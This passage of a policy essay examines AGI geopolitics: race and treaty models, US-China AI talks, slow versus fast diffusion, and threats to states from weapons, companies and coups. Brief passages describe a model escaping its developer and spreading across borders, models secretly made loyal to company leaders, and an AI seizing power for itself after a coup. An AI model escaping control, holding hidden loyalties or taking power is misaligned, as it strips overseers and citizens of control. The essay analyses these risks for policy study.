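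Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that keep investing until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can be stable even when the reward for racing exceeds c, if the baseline path pays better before AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10 and the baseline path pays 2 more per round than accelerating alone. If each country commits to one path until AGI arrives, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 17%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that the baseline path would pay better, because a company that releases a stronger model sooner may win customers. Threatening to accelerate permanently if the rival accelerates can help maintain restraint, but only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

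*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such a moratorium would last only if each government could check that the others were keeping to it.

### Limits that states could check

Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that would ban only superintelligence projects. They think a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable, and would leave technologies such as autonomous drones and hacking tools to separate agreements. Satellites would watch for very large data centres, and outside auditors, whistleblowers and mechanisms built into the chips would provide further evidence. States could protect some secrets by keeping the computers that train frontier models separate from those that run military AI.

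These checks wouldn't have to be perfect. In the coordination game with c at 30, a country that sees a 50% chance of its rival holding back will race. If inspections raised that estimate to 70%, the country would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman also expect trust to reinforce itself as states watch one another comply.

The obvious objection is that states would cheat, and that inspections thorough enough to catch them would expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later proposed two tests of whether a technology suits arms control. Outsiders should be able to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and the technology should not be so widespread in the armed forces and the economy that inspecting it would expose other secrets.

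Katzke and Futerman apply these tests to superintelligence and find the prospects promising. Vaynman and Volpe, in their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses often work identically and are deeply mixed together. The two pairs disagree largely because one is asking about superintelligence and the other about AI in general. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence isn't part of anyone's economy, since it doesn't exist yet. But companies already sell the frontier models that might lead to it, so an inspector might be unable to tell a bid for superintelligence from work on the next product. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. For AGI, at least, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems more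 accurate.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Its standards might include watermarks that inspectors could verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices or to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel would make later arms control easier, but a company could still lose control of a civilian model that carried the right watermark.

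Supporters of a treaty also disagree about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants to halt development of more powerful AI worldwide, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war might be enough to enforce a treaty, because no state would want to cheat if it trusted the others. That reasoning holds only in a trust dilemma. If a government thinks winning is worth the risk, trusting its rivals to hold back makes cheating more attractive.

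### Slowing down without a treaty

A country could also slow its own companies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws that would require frontier companies to assess the risks of their models and admit outside testers. The laws would also let the government block dangerous training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

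The waiting period would slow an intelligence explosion and give people time to study each model before it helped design its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it.

Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One company can do little by itself while its competitors continue, which is why Amodei wants laws that apply to all of them.

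The same problem arises between countries. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in 2025 that if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation, China would take advantage and win. The novelist Vernor Vinge argued more generally in 1993 that banning such advances would only ensure that someone else achieved them first. If Beijing were determined to race, a slower American programme could give China the lead without making the world much safer.

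There are two main replies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he sees no contradiction between safety and trying to win, because the point of winning is to have AI that works for people rather than against them. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence, for example by continuing to invest in chips and putting existing AI to better use. Neither reply removes the drawbacks of delay. How long the United States could wait depends on how large its lead is and whether China would wait too.

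### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China gave no date, and Washington issued no similar statement at first, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted.

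The first dialogue took place in September, when Xi visited Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They planned another exchange for November.

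The talks are officially called the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

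If the channel works, it could help when a developer loses control of a model. If a model escaped from an American company and spread to Chinese servers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the escape for an attack. But Washington would first have to learn of the escape from the company, and then admit the failure to its main rival.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge concerns the use of AI in war and doesn't limit how quickly anyone trains more powerful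 models. A company could lose control of a model that had no military role.

The pledge has not ended the race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the summit but added that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this thinks the gap between A and B is very large, which makes restraint harder in Abraham and colleagues' model. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

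Russia has no part in the AI dialogue. However, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit, where they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but agreed to no limits on weapons. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries, which could let Moscow ask about an AI accident that it might otherwise mistake for the start of an attack.

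## The case that AGI would shift power slowly and through ordinary means

Some scholars of technology and war expect AGI to affect the balance of power much as steam and electricity did, over decades and through factories, offices and schools. By contrast, people who want to win the race to AGI and people who want to stop it mostly agree that the first AGI would change the world within a few years. If the scholars are right, who uses AGI most widely matters more than who builds it first.

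### How the United States overtook Britain

Steam power, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, useful in almost every industry once firms have reorganised around them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the rise of great powers depends on how quickly such technologies spread through a country's whole economy. Historians have often explained it instead by which country invented the most in the new industries of its time.

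One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries credited with making the country the world's leading economy. They were better at spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts, which moved from gun factories to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could install and adapt machines that others had invented.

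The United States also had nearly twice Britain's population by 1900, and plenty of coal, iron and land, so it might have overtaken Britain anyway. But the case still counts against the idea that a country must invent a technology to lead with it.

Technologies take time to spread. An article from the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were a small part of the economy at first. If an industry that produces 2% of a country's output doubles its production with the same workers, national output rises by 2%. Larger gains require the rest of the economy to change too.

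### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that people can keep control of it and its effects will arrive only as fast as institutions adopt it. Their category includes technologies as major as electricity and the internet. They expect the economic transformation to take decades.

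Their argument separates four stages that people often treat as one. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product based on it. Individuals then use the editor to create simple apps, and in the last stage, adaptation, habits and organisations change. A benchmark measures only the invention. A hospital that bought a model that was better at diagnosis than its doctors would still have to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for its mistakes and persuade the doctors to act on its advice.

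AI progress in 2026 has widened the gap between what models can do and what most firms do with them. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, with solutions to 377 previously unresolved mathematics questions, with a bank chatbot that still can't sort out a funds transfer. It describes adoption by mainstream businesses as slow overall. One customer's experience with a bank is weak evidence, but the same article reports that Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, to place its engineers in non-technology companies. This suggests that its models are hard to put to work.

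In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers not to adopt the view that AI is a normal technology merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute that view. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors criticised Google's account of a team of AI agents that built an operating system for $916.92, pointing out that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

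Two months later, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that recursively improves itself. Even then, Narayanan argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reported early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Mint's article says that AI companies already use recursive self-improvement techniques on unreleased models, so Narayanan's exception may soon matter a good deal.

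Cyber operations are another exception, and the case for slow change is weakest there. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, separates the speed of economic change from the danger of misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for a large organisation to adopt anything. Governments employ attackers too. A military hacking unit is small and already works in software, so it might put a new model to use within days.

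### Five routes from AGI to power

CNAS identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. Each depends on a step that might fail, and CNAS warns that all five could work in complicated ways.

Economic growth is the most familiar way AGI could shift power. AGI might design a much cheaper battery, but the country gains little until somebody opens the mines, builds the plants and connects the batteries to the grid. The step most likely to hold back growth is investment in what new designs need.

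AGI could also give a state more influence over what people around the world read and believe, though its power to persuade them may be limited. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no message, however well worded, would make citizens or soldiers act against their core interests, and that people who suspected AGI propaganda might resist harder. This argument applies less to small matters, since someone who would never surrender to a foreign army might still let a foreign chatbot shape their opinion of a trade dispute.

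New military capabilities depend on armed forces integrating them. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if its uses became part of a country's military capabilities.

A state that lost control of an AGI would lose power, but its rival could gain only if the damage stayed inside that state's borders, which is doubtful with software that can copy itself. Large-scale damage also requires the system to have access to something important. If governments and companies adopt AI slowly, they have more time to restrict that access.

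The last mechanism is political, since mass unemployment might weaken a government or new wealth might strengthen it. Job losses may not cause political instability, because a government can support people who lose work. CNAS recommends programmes to do this, which would be much easier to run if jobs disappeared over 20 years rather than two.

### From a design to a fielded force

Suppose an American AGI designs a small interceptor that destroys attacking drones at a tenth of the present cost. The durations below, in months, are invented, and each stage begins when the previous one ends.

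| Stage | Ordinary programme | AI speeds up design only | AI speeds up most stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Building and testing prototypes | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Approving money and signing contracts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Setting up factories and suppliers | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Making the first 50,000 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Training units to use them | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 73 | 43 |

Even if AGI designed the interceptor instantly, the total would fall only from 96 months to 72. Engineers would still have to fly prototypes in rain, cold and radio jamming, then build new ones when those crashed. Congress would have to provide the money. Factories would need motors, explosives and machine tools. Soldiers would have to learn to use the interceptor without shooting down their own helicopters, and commanders would have to trust it enough to leave older guns behind.

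Suppose a rival gets the same design a year later but can set up factories and make the interceptors twice as fast. If AI speeds up only design, the rival still fields its force first, after 67 months including the year it lost, compared with 73 months for the inventor.

In real programmes these stages overlap, and armies at war skip some of them. In Ukraine, both sides adapt quickly because delay gets people killed. Some of the months in the table therefore result from peacetime choices, which a frightened government could reverse.

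In war, enemy adaptation also limits what better technology can achieve. Weisiger notes that each improvement in drones in Ukraine has led to new defences, from targeted jamming to simple netting. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army must keep replacing it. If factories make 10,000 interceptors a month and each lasts two months on average, the force levels off at about 20,000. A countermeasure that halves their survival time also halves the force, and a better design would help only until the enemy adapted again.

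Weisiger also doubts that superior intelligence would win battles easily. A sensible opponent avoids being predictable, so even a perfect planner sometimes loses. The German invasion of France in 1940 succeeded through a deception, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

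Weisiger argues that an AGI would have no reliable way to launch cyberattacks on systems kept off outside networks. Isolation does not protect a system completely, since Stuxnet reached isolated Iranian equipment, probably on a portable drive. Still, breaching one site falls far short of disabling a country. Weisiger concludes that leaders who understood these limits would have little reason to rush towards AGI or to attack a rival that was ahead.

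### Whether AGI could remove the obstacles itself

Critics reply that AGI would be more like a worker who learns the job than a tool that people must learn to use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI could do whatever lets skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. Patel adds that AGI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. He thinks firms use current models so little because the models lack necessary abilities. If so, slow adoption in 2026 is poor evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

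The comparison with immigrants fits office work, which an AGI could do through the same email and software that people use. It fits less well where law and trust matter. An experienced foreign surgeon cannot operate until a licensing board agrees, and a bank does not let a new employee move billions of dollars. But boards license surgeons one at a time, while a regulator that approved an AI system might be approving thousands of copies, so a long legal delay could end for all of them at once.

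Physical delays are harder to shorten. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it took almost all of those 11 months, even though money was abundant and the world was frightened. But vaccines usually take many years, so the case also shows how much governments can speed up testing and approval when they want something badly enough.

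AGI would probably shorten most of the stages in the table, as assumed in the last column. The overall pace would then depend on the slowest remaining stage. If robots could also build the factories, as supporters of very fast economic growth expect, several of these delays would shrink together and the argument for slow change would be much weaker. But somebody would first have to build enough robots in existing factories.

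### Why this favours a manufacturing country, and what it advises

If AGI makes design and planning cheap, value moves to what remains scarce, including factories, the people who can run them, and suppliers. China does more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing and the United States about a sixth. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debates focus too much on chips, frontier models and cloud computing. The United States is strong in these areas, so this focus makes its overall position look better than it is.

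Factories alone do not guarantee widespread use of AI, however. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* also finds it unclear whether China has an advantage in spreading AI, although Chinese industrial policy does build productive capacity. The United States may gain sooner from AI that does office work, since most of its economy is services, while China may gain more later from AI that runs machines.

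This view implies that Washington should spend more on adoption by training engineers, speeding up procurement and helping ordinary firms use existing models. CNAS (2025) said that careful, evidence-based strategies for this were lacking. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience and think chip controls do much less to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because rival states can match the frontier within months. CNAS advises Washington to balance near-term and long-term AI bets. It also advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country can still benefit from coming second.

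Beijing should keep putting AI into its factories, as its official plans already intend, and make sure that small firms in poorer provinces can find engineers to install it. The bigger risk for Beijing would be to sacrifice this work for a crash programme to build frontier AI.

Russia's army already uses foreign models. Moscow should extend that use to civilian industries such as energy and stop trying to build models that match the foreign ones. Adopting models would be cheaper than inventing them, but still hard, because many of Russia's best programmers have left and a country that is bad at inventing may also be bad at adopting.

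Smaller powers are making a similar bet. According to Segal, the European Union, India, Japan and others hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. But Segal warns that they might never catch up if advanced AI could rapidly improve itself.

### Planning without knowing who is right

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman offer a way to plan despite this disagreement in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain limited and uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds. A policymaker who recommends or opposes a crash programme has to say which world they are assuming.

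A stronger electricity grid would be useful in all eight worlds. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes most sense in the two where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. The number of worlds that favor a policy is not enough to decide whether to pursue it, because those two may be unlikely and still be the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. A government can keep some money and researchers at the frontier as insurance while putting most of its effort into adoption.

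It would also need to know when to change course. CNAS wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. If those measurements showed AI research speeding up while imitators fell further behind, the case for moving money from adoption to the frontier would be much stronger.

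## Whether AGI would end the nation-state or strengthen it: the arguments

People who say that AGI threatens the nation-state can mean three different things. One state might conquer another, as when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland in the 18th century. The nation-state might disappear as an institution, leaving companies, militias or a world authority to rule instead. Or the state might keep its borders, flag and army while its citizens lose their power over it.

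The same development can make one of these outcomes more likely and another less likely. The partition of Poland ended one state and enlarged three others, but it did not weaken the state as an institution. A government that used AGI to put down all opposition would be very secure, but its citizens would have no way to remove it. Conquest depends mainly on how far one country gets ahead of others, while the future of the state as an institution, and of citizens' power over it, depends more on what governments need from the people they rule.

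### Why rulers came to need their people

Europe had hundreds of small states and principalities with weak central governments in 1500, but only a handful of powerful nation-states remained by 1800 (Gennaioli and Voth, *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, 2012).

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that war explained much of this change. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compared European rulers to gangsters running protection rackets, though with the advantage of legitimacy. A ruler who wanted to defeat rivals needed money for an army and officials to collect it, and had to disarm local lords who might resist. Merchants and landowners paid partly because the ruler protected them from other armed men. In Tilly's account, war, taxation, protection and state-building all depended on one another. Labaree's *The State as Organized Crime* (2021) points out that the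 tax offices and bureaucracies resulted from these rulers' efforts to win wars, not from a plan to build modern states.

In *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, Bean (1973) also gave a military explanation for the nation-state's origins. Cannon could break down castle walls, and a minor lord couldn't afford many, so larger states had an advantage. Gennaioli and Voth add that expensive wars strengthened fairly cohesive states, whose rulers could raise the money, while divided states fell further behind.

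Rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to offer something in return. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on Tilly's later work to argue that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Factory work gave people more bargaining power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that a large manufacturing workforce makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

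AGI could change each of these relationships:

| What a government needs | Why it has depended on people | What AGI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Workers earn much of the income it taxes | Profits from AI could replace wages as the main tax base |
| Armed force | Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Machines could do the fighting and policing |
| Administration | Officials interpret rules and use their own judgement | AI could assess claims, collect taxes and draft laws |
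| Little armed competition | Only large organisations can raise an army | Cheap weapons could let small groups do great damage |

A government that no longer needed workers, soldiers or officials would be freer to ignore its people, but it would be weaker if it faced many well-armed groups. If Bean was right, much depends on whether AGI makes effective force more expensive or cheaper. Weapons that require vast data centres and robot factories would favour large states, as cannon did, whereas weapons that anyone could build from a downloaded model and ordinary parts would favour small groups.

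### Small groups with powerful weapons

Suppose 1,000 people know how to make a weapon that could kill millions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.1%. If AI gave the same ability to a million people who were no more violent, the chance would rise to about 63%. A government could then fail to protect its people even if almost nobody wanted to attack them.

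It is unclear how much AI would widen access to such weapons. RAND ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, using a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI was a "game changer" for biological threats or only a "force multiplier". The capability participants most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

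Drones are a less deadly but more immediate threat. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026) describes two attacks in June 2025 in which distance from the border gave the targets little protection. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia, after training the drones' software on photographs of an old bomber in a museum. Israel launched explosive quadcopters from inside Iran against radars and missile sites.

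The essay predicts that similar weapons will let rebels and terrorists weaken fragile states, especially in parts of the Middle East, Africa and Pakistan. Companies or warlords might then provide security where governments no longer could. The essay cites the precedent of the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed large parts of North America with British permission, raising militias and enforcing laws.

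However, governments with capable intelligence services carried out both of the June attacks. The attacks show that a state can reach deep into an enemy's territory, but not that a small group could do the same. Supporters of the argument can reply that the drones are cheap and that anyone can copy the software once it exists. But someone still has to find the targets, smuggle the drones past the border and avoid arrest.

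The argument also assumes that a state loses its authority if it fails to prevent attacks. The New Atlantis holds that a state's legitimacy depends partly on keeping people safe, so repeated failures would erode it. Yet states have survived plagues and world wars, and frightened people often want more government. A group that can release a virus also might not be able to collect taxes or run courts. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a technology that let small groups destroy cities, and concluded that a civilisation facing it would need extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. The same danger could therefore lead to more powerful states, or to a world authority above them.

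A democracy might be more exposed because its laboratories and borders are relatively open, although people who trust the authorities are more likely to report a suspicious neighbour or an unusual illness. A one-party state can watch its population more closely, but local officials may hide an outbreak for fear of punishment. An autocracy funded by oil depends on a few terminals and pipelines, which drones can reach. It can afford to defend them, but may leave poorer provinces to defend themselves.

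### Companies that outgrow governments

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argue in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that AI threatens nation-states' position as the world's main geopolitical actors. They describe an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. An AI company decides what its models will do and who may use them, and it usually understands them better than any regulator.

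The Ash Center (2024) at Harvard similarly objects that a few people at a few companies are deciding whether to build AGI, a technology that would affect everyone. In a democracy, the people are supposed to be sovereign, and the center argues that even a well-meaning company board cannot adequately represent them.

AGI would also make these companies richer. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that AI companies would collect a share of almost all economic activity by selling automated workers to other firms and to governments. This would give the companies economic power that only states once had. Meanwhile, governments might do less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* expects that, by default, AI will cause slow-moving governments to break up or retreat to a few core tasks.

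But wealth does not give a company the authority of a state. A company with a trillion dollars still depends on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to guard its buildings. Its data centres are fixed in place, so a government can tax them, cut off their electricity or send soldiers to occupy them. Bremmer and Suleyman reply that governments lack the expertise to control a technology that changes faster than they can legislate, and depend on the companies for that expertise. That is a good reason to expect weak regulation, but not to expect the state to disappear. They themselves want governments to bring companies into international rule-making.

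In a democracy, a company can lawfully resist the government by suing it, lobbying legislators and paying for political campaigns. It has fewer options in a one-party state, where the ruling party can put its own people in charge of the company. The risk there is that party officials come to depend on the company's advice. A resource-funded autocracy without frontier models of its own might have most to fear from a foreign company, which it could not command or easily replace.

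### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Drago and Laine worry mainly that AGI would remove a government's reasons to look after its people. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring them revenue and can threaten their hold on power. The Intelligence Curse describes this as the basis of the present social contract, since leaders cannot have an economy or an army without the people.

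Suppose a government spends 100 on educating someone, which adds 400 to that person's lifetime earnings. With taxes at 30%, the government gets back 120, a profit of 20. If competition from AI reduces the extra earnings to 100, the government gets back 30 and loses 70. It might still want educated citizens, but it would no longer make money by educating them.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state. Its rulers need only enough workers to extract and ship the resource. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have a stronger effect, because AI can replace those workers too and, unlike oil, will not run out. They suggest watching the sources of government revenue. In 2022, taxes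 on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Their own evidence shows that such income doesn't determine how a government behaves. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president there kept most of the money. Oman is therefore a counterexample to *Position*, a paper on taxing AI that lists it among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

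Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they had reason to fear one. This suggests that AGI's effect on revolts could matter more than its effect on taxes. Drago and Laine think that AI would let a government detect nearly all serious threats and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. If they are right, a ruler who had shared wealth out of fear of revolt could stop sharing it.

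The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people who become economically useless will be neglected. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who produce little but can vote. Norway had stable democratic institutions before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian example but think few countries could copy it. They also argue that a country which taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. A country with a large lead could more easily afford these payments.

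In a democracy, the outcome depends on whether elections can still change who controls the money and the armed forces. China's one-party government taxes a broad economy and has long justified its rule partly by rising living standards. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less need for productive workers, though it might still worry about unrest. AGI would change the source of revenue least in a state that already lives on natural resources, but it could remove that state's need for engineers and soldiers if the state could get the technology. Russia has few AI companies to tax, so the profits from AGI might go to American and Chinese firms and leave its government poorer.

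### How citizens could lose influence without a plot

Drago and Laine expect powerful people to keep control, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even presidents and company directors might gradually lose influence to AI systems that nobody intended to put in charge. They argue that people keep institutions working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or going on strike, and partly because institutions cannot function without them. The second source of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without people.

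In one hypothetical case, a finance ministry uses AI to draft tax rules because it works faster than the staff. The ministry then hires fewer tax lawyers. After some years nobody there fully understands the rules, so the minister asks another AI system to check them. Companies use AI to find gaps, and the ministry responds by making the rules more complicated. Elections continue, but a new minister who wanted a simpler system would have to ask the AI what was possible.

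Each step toward automation makes sense to the people who take it. Kulveit and colleagues identify several pressures on governments to keep automating, including competition with other states and the lower cost of automated administration. They also argue that fixing one problem may worsen another. For example, if a government taxes AI to support unemployed people, those people come to depend on the government, and the government comes to depend on AI profits.

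*Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process, and that they start before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. An early tax might protect people's incomes, but without other reforms it would not restore the bargaining power people had when governments needed them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, as bank customers do when they fear a collapse and cause it by withdrawing their savings. If workers expected AGI to make them powerless, they might organise before it arrived. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden changes of direction, some of which could slow the spread of AI.

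Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that people might notice the problem and still be unable to coordinate. Companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits influencing politicians and public opinion, and a government with good surveillance could break up protests before they grew. Both points are weaker early in the process, when firms still need workers and armies still need soldiers, because a strike or a refusal to obey orders can stop them. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

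Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats an extreme version of this decline as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large effects. In this scenario, AGI concentrates the world economy, democratic institutions break down and human productivity collapses.

Democracies have the most formal ways to reverse course, but voters might see no reason to use them while services were improving. In a one-party state, automation appeals to leaders because AI officials would not take bribes or build their own followings, but leaders could also lose the rival sources of information that might tell them the system was failing. The change would be less visible in a resource-funded autocracy, where most citizens already have little influence, but the ruler would no longer need the officials and officers who can now bargain for a share of the money.

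### A coup that needs very few people

Citizens could also lose power suddenly. Seizing a government normally takes many people, any of whom may refuse or warn the authorities. If a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, it has about a 2% chance of staying secret. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 82%. These figures assume that each person decides independently.

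In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. A company's leaders could secretly make a model loyal to themselves, and the armed forces might later adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

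The argument requires that the AI obey the plotters. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and would have few people available to control it. A system with its own aims could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but one who wrongly trusted the system could still overthrow an elected government, and citizens would be no better off if the AI ended up in power instead of the plotter.

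A coup also needs machines that already have access to weapons, communications and money. Davidson and colleagues expect governments to grant that access because of military competition. A small group would find it harder to stage a coup if armies granted access slowly or required several people to approve important orders.

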